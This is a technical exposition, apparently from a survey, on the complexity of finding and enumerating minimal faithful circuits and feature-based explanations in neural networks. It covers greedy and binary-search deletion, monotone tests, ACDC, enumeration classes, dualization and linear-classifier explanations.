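A single greedy pass tries deleting each of the n components once, so it uses n faithfulness tests. It can miss deletions that become possible only later. For example, a network might have three neurons, p, q and s, where p and q each add 1 to the output, s subtracts 1, and the network gives class 1 if the total is at least 1. The full total is 1. A pass in the order p, q, s can't delete p or q, because the total would drop to 0, but it can delete s, which raises the total to 2. It ends with {p, q}, although deleting either neuron would now leave a total of 1 and keep the output in class 1.

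A second pass deletes p. Repeating the passes until one deletes nothing always produces a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case each pass deletes only one component, so the number of tests is n + (n − 1) + … + 1, or about n²/2.

The circuit {p, q} is not even quasi-minimal, because it still works when either neuron is removed. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove only that a single pass reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. In this example, that circuit is the whole network, which fails when p is removed.

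Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimality as a relaxation that stays tractable, and their algorithm for it is a binary search:

1. Put the components in any order. Deleting none of them, then the first, then the first two, and so on produces a chain of n + 1 circuits, from the whole network down to the empty circuit.
2. The whole network passes and the empty circuit fails. Test the circuit halfway between them.
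3. If it passes, it replaces the passing end of the chain. If it fails, it replaces the failing end. Test the new halfway point, and continue.
4. Stop when a passing circuit and a failing one are neighbours. They differ by a single component, the *breaking point*. Return the passing circuit.

Each test halves the chain, so about log₂ n tests are enough. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides GPT-2 Small into about 32,000 edges. With that many components, binary search needs 15 tests, a single greedy pass needs 32,000, and repeated passes could need about 512 million.

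This binary search needs only a pass at the start of the chain and a failure at the end, whereas binary search usually requires a sorted list, with all the passes before all the failures. Each step leaves a shorter range that still starts with a pass and ends with a failure, so the search always finds a pass followed directly by a failure. For example, if the researcher deletes the XOR network's components in the order v₆, v₅, v₄, v₃, v₂, v₁, the seven circuits in the chain pass, pass, fail, pass, fail, pass and fail. The search tests {v₁, v₂, v₃}, which passes, and then {v₁, v₂}, which fails, so it returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} with v₃ as the breaking point.

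This circuit is better than the one greedy deletion finds, and it took two tests instead of six, but the search found it only because of the order it used. In the reverse order, from v₁ to v₆, both tests fail and the search returns the whole network. The order v₁, v₃, v₅, v₆, v₂, v₄ happens to give the subset-minimal pair {v₂, v₄}.

The search requires the empty circuit to fail the test, which it does not always do. In one experiment, Hadad and colleagues found that the test held with every component removed, and they left that case out of their results.

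### Monotone tests

A faithfulness test is *monotone* if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. With a monotone test, a single greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit. To prove this, suppose the pass returns C, but some proper subset C′ of C also passes.

1. Choose a component i that is in C but not in C′.
2. When the pass reached i, its current circuit D contained all of C, because the pass only ever deletes. It kept i, so D without i failed.
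3. But D without i contains C′, which passes. By monotonicity D without i passes too, which is a contradiction.

The XOR network violates monotonicity at once. {v₁} passes, {v₁, v₂} outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂ and fails, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes again.

Monotonicity also greatly reduces the number of tests needed to check that a given circuit is subset-minimal. For a circuit with k components and a monotone test, it is enough to remove each component on its own, which takes k tests. If the test is an arbitrary black box, any untried subset might pass, so a full check has to cover nearly all 2ᵏ subsets, or about 3 × 10²⁰ for a circuit of 68 edges.

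Binary search also becomes more useful under a monotone test, because the component at the breaking point belongs to every faithful circuit inside the one the search returns. A researcher can therefore keep that component, search again among the rest, and stop when the kept components pass the test on their own. This gives a subset-minimal circuit of k components in roughly k log₂ n tests, or about a thousand tests for 68 edges out of 32,000.

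Even then, a circuit of minimum size remains hard to find. The network that encodes cliques, used earlier to prove that finding small circuits is NP-hard, has a monotone test. On the input used there, every signal raises the output, so adding a neuron never makes a circuit fail. Greedy deletion quickly finds a subset-minimal circuit in this network, but that circuit may not be the smallest. In the four-vertex example, a pass that starts by deleting the edge neuron for ab ends with nine neurons, while the smallest circuit has eight. The catalogue leaves open whether a subset-minimal circuit can always be found quickly when the test is not monotone.

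| Notion | What must fail the test | Circuits in the XOR network | Tests to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | the circuit without one particular component | 16 | about log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | the circuit without any one component | 8 | up to about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | every proper subset | 5 | n if the test is monotone |
| Minimum-size | every smaller circuit in the network | 1 | NP-hard even if the test is monotone |

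### How often is a real test monotone?

Hadad and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Their test runs the circuit on every input in one region, the input domain. It replaces the components outside the circuit with the values they take on any input in a second region, the patching domain, and the output must stay within the tolerance for every such combination. The test is monotone if two things hold:

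- the patching domain contains the input domain;
- activations are *closed under concatenation*, which means that if some components take their values from one input in the patching domain and the others take theirs from another, a single input in that domain produces the whole combination.

This works because adding a component c to a circuit that passes only reduces the combinations of values on which the circuit must pass. In the larger circuit, c computes its own value instead of receiving a patched one. Under the two conditions, c also takes that value somewhere in the patching domain, and a single input there produces both that value and all the remaining patched values. The smaller circuit has therefore already been tested on this combination and passed, so the larger circuit passes too.

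The first condition depends on how the regions are chosen. Almost no deep network can meet the second if it is taken literally. Suppose a neuron in the second layer is computed entirely from the first layer. Take the first layer's values from one input and the neuron's value from another. Closure requires a single input that produces both, but the first layer's values already determine the neuron's value, so the neuron must have the same value on both inputs. Since the two inputs were arbitrary, the neuron must be constant over the whole patching domain.

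Even within one layer, closure requires the neurons to vary independently. Suppose both domains of the XOR network consist of all four inputs, and we patch with values from other inputs instead of zeros. {v₁} still passes, because v₂ and v₃ receive the same patched value and cancel, as do v₄ and v₅. {v₁, v₂} still fails, because v₂ now takes its value from the current input and v₃ from a different one, so they may not cancel. No single input makes v₂ and v₃ differ, so closure fails, and so does monotonicity.

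In their minimality experiment, Hadad and colleagues used a digit classifier with hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons. They let each pixel vary by up to 0.01 in the input domain and 0.012 in the patching domain, which satisfies the first condition. They don't report checking the second, which, by the argument above, would require the 11 neurons of the second hidden layer to stay constant throughout the region. The circuits from their greedy search are therefore proven to be faithful but not proven to be subset-minimal, though they may well be.

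The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The clique network's test is monotone without meeting it, because no component suppresses another. Trained networks usually have weights of both signs, so this reason seldom applies to them either. One could also make the test monotone by definition, counting a circuit as faithful only if it and every larger circuit containing it pass the original test. In the XOR network, only {v₁, …, v₅} and the whole network meet this stricter standard, so the five components that greedy deletion returns are subset-minimal after all, but under the stricter test. Checking that test directly can take exponentially many runs of the original one.

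### Successive deletion in language models

ACDC, the automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, is a greedy pass of this kind over the edges of a transformer. It starts with the full network and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries removing the incoming edges one by one, replacing each edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt in which the behaviour does not arise. It measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's using the KL divergence. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves it out permanently.

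One test case for ACDC was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Unlike the greedy pass in the theorems, ACDC compares each deletion with the current circuit rather than the full model, so it has no fixed test for whether a circuit passes. Thousands of deletions that each raise the divergence by slightly less than τ can add up to a large total, and a deletion that happens to undo earlier damage always passes. The guarantees above need a fixed test, so they do not apply to ACDC as published. They apply to a version that rejects any deletion that takes the total divergence over a set limit, though subset-minimality also requires the test to be monotone.

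There is some evidence that adding a component to a circuit that passes a test on a language model can make it fail. In two of the hand-analysed circuits that Conmy and colleagues tried to recover, earlier researchers had found "negative" components that harm performance on the task. If a circuit must score above some level on the task to pass, adding such a component to one that barely passes can make it fail, just as s did to p. ACDC missed the negative attention heads in one of these circuits when it optimised the task score. When it used the KL divergence instead, it found negative components only at very small thresholds. This evidence concerns graded scores, and whether a particular pass-or-fail test is affected depends on where the researcher sets the pass mark.

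The user also has to choose the order of deletion. Conmy and colleagues worked from later layers to earlier ones, and report one case in which the order changed the result. Order can matter even with a monotone test, because a network may have several subset-minimal circuits and the order determines which one the pass reaches.

### What each weaker notion gives up

Every part of a subset-minimal circuit is needed, but the circuit may not be the shortest explanation. The XOR network has subset-minimal circuits of one and two components, and they describe different mechanisms. {v₁} reads x₂ directly, while {v₂, v₄} recovers it by combining x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. If two behaviours have subset-minimal circuits of different sizes, the difference may only reflect the order in which the search deleted components.

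Relaxing the requirement to local minimality is worse, because the explanation can then be wrong, not just long. Ablating either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}. A researcher who ablates one component at a time, as is usual, would conclude that both matter and describe a computation involving x₁, even though x₁ has no effect on the network's output.

Accepted standards for circuits allow this sort of case. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the formal criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed alongside a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. They found circuits that are faithful, complete (nothing relevant is missing) and minimal by these criteria but contain smaller circuits that also meet all three. They also found incomplete circuits that become complete when components are removed, so the formal measure of completeness is not monotone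 either. It is unclear how common such cases are in trained models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests, including one for minimality, to six published circuits. The hand-written synthetic circuits fitted the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

Ablating the breaking point of a quasi-minimal circuit is certain to disable the circuit, so Adolfi and colleagues value these circuits mainly for prediction and control. The definition guarantees very little about the other components. It doesn't limit the number of superfluous neurons, so a whole network is quasi-minimal if it has one component whose removal disables it. The breaking point may not belong in the explanation either. In the binary search above, the breaking point was v₃, but the circuit still works if v₂ and v₃ are both removed.

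In the digit experiment by Hadad and colleagues, binary search was faster than the greedy pass but found larger circuits. Checking a circuit from either method for local minimality takes only one test per component. Testing every pair as well would have exposed v₂ and v₃. For a circuit of 68 edges, that adds 2,278 tests, far fewer than the 32,000 in the original pass.

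## Measuring running time against the size of the answer

The searches described so far stop after finding one circuit. But the XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits, and a researcher who sees only one cannot tell how many others would explain the behaviour equally well. Listing all the circuits would show this, but the list can be very long. If a behaviour needs one neuron from each of m duplicated pairs, it has 2ᵐ subset-minimal circuits, which is about a billion for 30 pairs. No algorithm can write out 2ᵐ circuits in time polynomial in the size of the network. Theorists therefore measure a listing algorithm's running time against the length of the list as well as the size of the input.

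### From convex hulls to long lists

A classic example from computational geometry is finding the convex hull of n points in the plane, which is the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. The gift wrapping method starts at the lowest point, which must be a corner of the hull. It scans the other points for one where the line through it and the current corner has all the remaining points on one side. That point is the next corner, and the method repeats the scan from there until it returns to the start.

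Gift wrapping n points whose hull has h corners takes h scans, or about nh steps. For a million points whose hull has ten corners, that is 10 million steps. If the million points all lie on a circle, every point is a corner and gift wrapping takes about 10¹² steps. Methods based on sorting take about n log n steps (20 million here) whatever the shape. In 1996 Timothy Chan published an algorithm that takes about n log h steps, so it is faster than sorting when the hull is small and about as fast when the hull is large.

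A hull has at most n corners, so the saving is modest. Output sensitivity matters more when the answers can outnumber the input exponentially. According to Strozecki (2021), in *Enumeration Complexity*, the basic standards for such problems go back to a 1988 paper by Johnson, Yannakakis and Papadimitriou. Suppose an input of size n has s answers. An algorithm that lists them without repeats runs in

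- *output-polynomial time* if, for some polynomial p, it finishes within p(n, s) steps;
- *incremental polynomial time* if it prints the first k answers within p(n, k) steps, for every k up to s, and finishes within p(n, s) steps;
- *polynomial delay* if at most p(n) steps pass before the first answer, between consecutive answers, and between the last answer and stopping.

The third definition follows *Efficient Logspace Classes for Enumeration, Counting, and Uniform Generation* (Arenas, Croquevielle and colleagues, 2019). Some authors allow a longer, but still polynomial, wait before the first answer. Each standard implies the ones above it in the list.

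The problem of listing every distinct union of one or more given sets shows how they differ. If the input is the twenty sets {1}, {2}, …, {20}, the answers are the 1,048,575 non-empty subsets of {1, 2, …, 20}. A simple algorithm starts with the given sets and keeps adding unions of pairs of known sets until no pair gives a new one.

If the algorithm sorts the answers by size before printing them, it still runs in output-polynomial time, but someone who wants ten answers has to wait until it has found all million. If it prints each answer as soon as it finds it, it runs in incremental polynomial time. Once it knows k sets, it tries at most k(k − 1)/2 pairs before it finds another set or stops. That limit grows with the list, and the algorithm has to try about 550 billion pairs to confirm that the full list is complete. Polynomial delay requires a different algorithm, in which the limit on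 the wait between answers does not grow with the list.

Strozecki explains that a problem whose answers are quick to check can be solved in incremental polynomial time exactly when some polynomial-time procedure can take any partial list of answers and either find a missing one or report that the list is complete. This description is often easier to work with than the original definition.

If an algorithm always prints its first k answers within k · p(n) steps, it can be modified to have polynomial delay, even if the answers come in bursts separated by long gaps. The modified algorithm holds the answers in a queue and releases one every p(n) steps. The queue might grow exponentially long, but Strozecki describes a way to get almost the same delay with little extra memory.

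### Extending partial answers

The most common way to get polynomial delay is to build each answer one element at a time, continuing with a partial answer only if some full answer contains it. Mary and Strozecki (2015) call this backtrack search in *Efficient enumeration of solutions produced by closure operations*. It needs an *extension test* to decide whether a partial answer can be completed.

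The union problem has an easy test for whether a partial answer can be completed. Once the search has decided to include some elements and exclude others, the test discards every input set that contains an excluded element and takes the union of the remaining sets. If at least one set remains and the union contains every included element, the union completes the partial answer. Otherwise no completion exists, because only the remaining sets could contribute to one.

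For the input sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, the search branches on 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and tries leaving each number out before putting it in.

1. Leave 1 out. Only {2, 3} remains, and the test passes.
2. Leave 2 out as well. No set remains, so the search abandons this branch. It puts 2 in instead, and {2, 3} passes.
3. Leave 3 out. Again no set remains, so 3 must go in.
4. Leave 4 out. The answer {2, 3} is complete, and the search prints it. Putting 4 in fails, because {2, 3} does not contain 4.
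5. Return to the first decision and put 1 in. All four sets now remain. The search continues in the same way and prints {1, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4}.

The whole search makes 22 tests, five of which fail. Every partial answer that passes leads to at least one full answer, so the search never explores a branch that contains no answer. Between two answers, it goes back up through at most n decisions and down through at most n, with one or two tests at each. If the test takes polynomial time, the wait between answers is also polynomial. With the 20 one-element sets, each test checks at most 400 entries, so every wait stays below about 25,000 steps, even after a million answers.

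But stopping early can produce answers that are nearly alike. On that input, the first ten answers all leave out the numbers 1 to 16 and differ only in the last four. Ten circuits from a search that stops early might likewise be ten variations on one circuit. Arenas and colleagues observe that fast listing algorithms for database queries often return very similar answers first, and they study drawing answers uniformly at random as an alternative.

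For simple models such as decision trees, algorithms can list some kinds of explanation based on input features with polynomial delay. There is a more basic obstacle for circuits.

### Why some lists are out of reach

If it is NP-hard to decide whether an input has any answers, then no output-polynomial algorithm can list them unless P = NP. Suppose an algorithm finishes within p(n, s) steps, and run it for p(n, 0) steps, the most it may take when there are no answers. The input has no answers exactly when the algorithm has stopped by then without listing any, so this would decide an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

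- If it has printed something, an answer exists.
- If it has stopped without printing anything, there is none.
- If it is still running, s cannot be 0, so an answer exists.

Whatever the outcome, polynomial work is enough to settle an NP-hard question. Reading only the first ten answers does not help, because any algorithm that runs in incremental polynomial time or with polynomial delay also runs in output-polynomial time.

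Conversely, if P = NP, every extension test for short, quickly checkable answers takes polynomial time, so backtrack search lists all such answers with polynomial delay.

The argument applies directly to local circuits of at most u neurons, because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no output-polynomial algorithm can list them all. The same reasoning applies to listing bounded-size solutions for ablation, clamping and patching.

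Listing can be feasible even when counting is hard. Counting the inputs that a perceptron puts in class 1 is #P-complete, but they are easy to list, because the extension test only has to set each undecided feature to the value that favours class 1 and check the result. A listing algorithm may take exponential time if the list is exponentially long, whereas a counting algorithm must finish in polynomial time however many inputs there are. For a multilayer network, listing is hard too, because deciding whether any input gives class 1 is NP-complete.

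The argument does not apply when an answer always exists. A network is faithful to itself, so if the empty circuit fails the test, some non-empty part of the network is a subset-minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find one in general, but the greedy pass finds one quickly when the test is monotone.

Even then, listing the rest can be hard. Strozecki illustrates this with logical formulas, counting the all-zero assignment as an answer whether or not it satisfies the formula. Every formula therefore has an answer, but an algorithm that has printed this one still has to find out whether there are others. The argument above needs only a small change. If r answers are already known, we run the algorithm for p(n, r) steps and check whether it stops without printing anything new.

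A similar construction works for subset-minimal circuits, even under a monotone test.

1. Take a formula that joins several clauses by AND, where each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. For each variable xᵢ, create a neuron aᵢ for "xᵢ is true" and a neuron bᵢ for "xᵢ is false". Both output 1 on the chosen input.
2. Let the later layers output class 1 if both neurons of some pair are on, or if every clause has at least one of its neurons on.
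3. Treat only the aᵢ and bᵢ as components, so that the later layers always stay intact.

Each pair {aᵢ, bᵢ} is a subset-minimal circuit, unless a single neuron satisfies every clause, in which case the formula is obviously satisfiable. Any other subset-minimal circuit contains no complete pair, so it must satisfy every clause without making any variable both true and false. For the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)", the subset-minimal circuits are the pairs {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂}, plus {a₁, b₂} and {a₂, b₁}, which represent the formula's two solutions. If a formula with m variables has no solution, the list ends after the m pairs. An output-polynomial algorithm would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

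So a user can get m circuits immediately, yet finding one more can still be NP-hard. The construction protects the later layers from ablation. This is a legitimate choice of components, but in the catalogue's setting every neuron can be ablated, so the construction does not settle how hard it is to list circuits there.

### Minimal hitting sets

Researchers have not been able to determine whether listing all the *minimal hitting sets* of a collection of sets is easy or hard. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its elements would make it stop being a hitting set.

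On input (1, 1, 1), the three-input network from the beginning has two sufficient reasons, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Their minimal hitting sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, which are exactly the network's contrastive reasons. Similarly, a complete list of minimal faithful circuits lets us compute the minimal blocking sets, and algorithms that list circuits and blocking sets together use this connection.

The problem is also called *monotone dualization* because it amounts to rewriting an AND of ORs as an OR of ANDs. For the two sufficient reasons, "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃)" becomes "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)". "Monotone" means that the formulas contain no negations.

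A greedy pass quickly finds one minimal hitting set, but backtrack search does not list them all with polynomial delay, because testing whether a partial answer can be extended to a minimal hitting set is NP-complete. Each chosen element must hit some set that no other chosen element hits. The partial answer {x₁, x₂} fails in the example because x₁ hits both sets, which leaves none that only x₂ hits. In a large collection, keeping such a set for one element can prevent keeping one for another, so it is hard to decide whether every chosen element can have one.

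Recognising a complete list is enough, though. In the *duality test*, an algorithm receives a collection H and a list L of some of its minimal hitting sets, and decides whether L contains all of them. Elbassioni (2026) notes in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* that if the test returns a missing hitting set whenever L is incomplete, s + 1 calls list all s minimal hitting sets. Each of the first s calls adds a hitting set, and the last confirms that none is missing.

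Fredman and Khachiyan published the best known duality tests in 1996. Both tests choose an element v and split the problem into two cases. If v is in the hitting set, the sets in H that contain v are already hit, and only the others remain. If v is not in the hitting set, the remaining elements have to hit every set. L is complete exactly when it is complete in both cases. For example, suppose H consists of {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, and L contains {x₁} but lacks {x₂, x₃}. If x₁ is in the hitting set, both sets are hit and L is complete. If x₁ is not, the sets shrink to {x₂} and {x₃}, and L has no member without x₁ that could hit them, which shows that {x₂, x₃} is missing.

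The running time depends on choosing v well. Let N be the size of H and L together, and pick a subset of the elements by tossing a fair coin for each one. If L is complete, the subset must either miss some set in H entirely or contain some member of L. A set with r elements has a 2⁻ʳ chance of being missed and the same chance of being contained. Over all the sets in H and L, these chances add up to at least 1, so at least one set has a chance of at least 1/N and therefore has at most log₂ N elements.

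Suppose this short set belongs to H. Every member of L hits it, so one of its elements lies in at least a 1/log₂ N share of L. With that element as v, the case where v is out loses this share of L, and the case where v is in loses at least the short set from H. If the short set belongs to L, the roles are reversed. One case always shrinks substantially, which keeps the number of cases well below exponential.

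Fredman and Khachiyan's simpler algorithm takes N^O(log² N) steps, and the faster one takes N^O(log N / log log N). Both bounds are *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows very slowly with N. If the hidden constant in the faster bound were 1, the exponent would be about 4.6 when N is a million and 7.5 when N is a trillion. The problem is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP.

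Researchers have found faster algorithms for many special cases. For instance, output-polynomial algorithms exist when every set in the collection has at most a fixed number of elements. *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (Mary, 2024) gives an incremental polynomial time algorithm for a broader case that includes many earlier ones.

### The search for a polynomial algorithm

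In October 2026, the general question seemed for about two weeks to have a negative answer. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) reduced 3SAT to the duality test. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula whose clauses each contain at most three variables or negated variables has a solution.

1. Divide the formula's n variables into k blocks, and create one element for each way of setting the variables in a block.
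2. Create one set for each block, containing all its elements, and one for each clause, containing the elements that satisfy it. A solution to the formula picks one element from each block and hits everything, so it gives a minimal hitting set with exactly k elements.
3. Some minimal hitting sets contain two conflicting elements from the same block. To keep these small, replace each set by many larger versions, arranged so that any such pair hits almost all of them. These unwanted hitting sets then have at most 2t elements, for a number t with 2t smaller than k.
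4. List all the minimal hitting sets of at most 2t elements by brute force. The list is complete exactly when the formula has no solution.

The resulting collections have size about 2 to the power n^(2/3), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time duality test would solve 3SAT in about that time. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) is the conjecture that 3SAT has no algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so if ETH holds, dualization has no output-polynomial algorithm.

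But later the same month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted ETH with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found, and a computer has checked the proof. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time. The reduction by Kobayashi and colleagues is still valid, but its conclusion now needs a different assumption. Refuting ETH requires only a 3SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, while a polynomial-time duality test would give 3SAT an exponent of about n^(2/3). A hypothesis that 3SAT needs a larger exponent than that would therefore rule the test out again.

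The refutation does not affect solvers in use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

It does affect the theory of listing. Strozecki's proof that incremental polynomial time covers more problems than polynomial delay also assumed ETH, at least for problems whose answers are quick to check. Strozecki had already posed the open problem of weakening that assumption.

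Whether dualization has an output-polynomial algorithm is therefore open again, but Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms do not run in output-polynomial time. Elbassioni proved, without any unproven assumption, that each makes more than polynomially many recursive calls on some inputs, whichever permitted element it branches on. The simpler algorithm can make N^Ω(log N) calls, so the exponent does grow with log N. Implementations of both run much faster than their upper bounds suggest. The hard inputs in Elbassioni's proof are artificial, like those in the proofs about circuits.

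### Listing with an oracle

Researchers who still want to list circuits of bounded size can give the hard part to a solver. *A Complexity Theory for Hard Enumeration Problems* (Creignou, Kröll and colleagues, 2016) defines versions of polynomial delay and incremental polynomial time in which an algorithm can call an oracle and each call counts as one step.

With an NP oracle, backtrack search lists local circuits of at most u neurons with polynomial delay. The extension test checks whether some faithful circuit within this size limit includes certain neurons and excludes others, which is a problem in NP. The number of oracle calls between one circuit and the next is at most a small multiple of the number of neurons, but this does not bound the waiting time, which also depends on how long each call takes.

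The length of the questions also matters. A common alternative to backtrack search is to ask a solver for any circuit, add a condition that forbids it, and ask again. This takes only one question per circuit, but after a million circuits the question includes a million extra conditions. In backtrack search, the questions stay about as long as the original problem.

Creignou and colleagues prove that polynomial delay with an oracle for problems solvable in polynomial time is exactly as powerful as incremental polynomial time without one. An ordinary algorithm gains nothing from such an oracle because it could compute the answers itself. A listing algorithm can gain from it by building up a question that contains every answer found so far. The oracle can then process all of those answers, and the call counts as a single step. Creignou and colleagues therefore define a stricter class in which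 every question must have length polynomial in the size of the original input.

An NP oracle is probably not enough to list the global circuits of at most u neurons with polynomial delay. Deciding whether any such circuit exists is Σ₂-complete. If an algorithm with an NP oracle could list them with polynomial delay, we could decide this with polynomially many NP calls by running the algorithm for the longest time allowed before its first output. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider unlikely. An oracle for Σ₂ questions restores polynomial delay, but each call has to search over circuits and all possible inputs at once.

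## Listing the input features that explain a prediction

Theorists know more about explanations made of input features than about circuits, partly because they have studied them in models much simpler than neural networks. For several kinds of model, they have worked out how hard it is to find one sufficient reason and how hard it is to list them all. In some models, one sufficient reason can be found quickly even though listing them all is intractable.

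Besides multilayer networks, the comparison covers four kinds of model:

- A *linear classifier* adds up one contribution per feature and compares the total with a threshold. The perceptron is an example.
- A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class.
- A *decision graph* works in the same way, but its branches can rejoin, which often makes it much smaller than a tree.
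- A *monotone classifier* is any model whose predicted class never goes down when a feature goes up.

| Model | One sufficient reason | Minimum-size sufficient reason | All sufficient reasons for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | P | P | polynomial delay |
| Decision tree | P | NP-hard | as hard as dualization |
| Decision graph | P | NP-hard | at least as hard as dualization |
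| Monotone classifier | P | NP-hard | no output-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP |
| Multilayer ReLU network | NP-hard | Σ₂-complete | no output-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP |

### The cost of one explanation

Sufficiency is monotone, so a greedy pass can find a sufficient reason in n checks by trying to free each of the n features in turn. To find a contrastive reason, a similar pass starts with every feature free and tries to fix each one in turn.

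The running time therefore depends on how long it takes to check whether a set of features is sufficient. For trees and decision graphs, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, check a set by walking through the graph from the top. The walk follows the input's branch at features in the set and every branch at other features. The set is sufficient if every leaf the walk reaches gives the original class. This check takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

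For a multilayer ReLU network, the check is coNP-complete, and no other method of finding a sufficient reason can avoid the difficulty. If a network outputs class 0 on every input, its only sufficient reason is the empty set. Finding one sufficient reason for a class-0 prediction would therefore determine whether the network ever outputs class 1, which is an NP-complete problem.

Which of the simpler models is easier to explain depends on the kind of explanation requested. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for perceptrons but NP-complete for decision graphs that test each feature at most once on any path. Counting how many settings of the free features give class 1 is easy for those graphs but #P-complete for perceptrons.

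A sufficient reason must hold for every setting of the free features, however unlikely, so it can be very long. People often relax the definition to require only that the prediction stay the same with some probability, such as 70%, when the free features take random values. This makes the problem harder. On the input (1, 0, 1), the three-input network from the first section outputs 1. If all inputs are equally likely, fixing x₁ preserves that output with probability 75%. Fixing x₂ as well lowers the probability to 50%, and fixing all three features raises it to 100%. The test is no longer monotone, because adding a feature to a set that passes can make it fail. Arenas and others proved in 2022 that finding a subset-minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

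*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that averaging over all the inputs restores monotonicity. Fixing x₂ alone lowers the probability for (1, 0, 1) from 37.5% to 25% but raises the average over all eight inputs from 53% to 56%. A greedy pass can therefore find a subset-minimal global explanation of a decision tree in polynomial time. It can do the same for any model, including a neural network, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The local versions of these problems remain NP-hard.

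The result for neural networks is weaker than it sounds because, with a fixed dataset, the method compares each input only with the rows that match it on the fixed features. If some feature has a different value in every row, fixing that feature leaves no other row to compare, so it alone counts as a complete explanation.

Another possible compromise is to accept an explanation that is only roughly the best. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, study this for counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that produce a requested output. They minimise

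(output − requested output)² + λ · (cost of the changes),

where the user chooses the weight λ. The models are ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar training examples, all with binary inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model.

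The factor can be this large because λ can be tiny. Suppose a model encodes a logical formula, so that it gives the requested output on the formula's solutions and misses by at least 1 on all other inputs. With a small enough λ, the total is close to zero for a solution and at least 1 for every other input. An algorithm with any such guarantee would therefore have to return a solution whenever one exists. The theorem mostly shows how hard it is to find any input that gives the requested output, and has little bearing on the case where someone already has a counterfactual and wants a shorter one.

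(The survey tables in the same paper list minimum-size sufficient reasons as easy for decision trees and monotone classifiers. The algorithms they cite find subset-minimal ones.)

### Linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are the only class in the table for which everything is easy. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that lists all the sufficient reasons for a prediction, with a delay of about n log n steps between reasons.

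Take a classifier with five binary features that outputs class 1 when its score is above zero, where

score = 5x₁ + 4x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅ − 4.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) the score is 8. For each feature, the algorithm computes the *drop*, the most that changing it could lower the score. The drops are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Changing x₃ from 0 to 1 lowers the score because its weight is negative. The prediction cannot change as long as the drops of the free features add up to less than 8. The five drops add up to 15, so a set of fixed features is sufficient exactly when its drops add up to more than 7.

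Adding features in decreasing order of drop until their total exceeds 7 gives a smallest sufficient reason, here {x₁, x₂} with a total of 9. This works because every feature adds one to the size of the reason, so swapping a feature for one with a larger drop raises the total without changing the size. If items could have different sizes, reaching a total with the smallest combined size would be NP-hard.

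To list all the sufficient reasons, the algorithm considers the features from the largest drop to the smallest, trying each one first as fixed and then as free. It prints the fixed set as soon as its total exceeds 7. It abandons a branch if fixing all the remaining features would not bring the total above 7.

1. Fix x₁ and x₂. The total is 9, so print {x₁, x₂}.
2. Free x₂ and fix x₃. The total is 8, so print {x₁, x₃}.
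3. Free x₃ too. Fixing x₄ gives 7, which is not enough, and adding x₅ gives 8, so print {x₁, x₄, x₅}. Freeing x₄ instead would leave at most 5 + 1 = 6, so abandon that branch.
4. Free x₁. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ gives 9, so print {x₂, x₃, x₄}.
5. Free x₄ and fix x₅. The total is 8, so print {x₂, x₃, x₅}.
6. The remaining branches free x₁ together with x₂ or x₃. They can reach at most 7, so stop.

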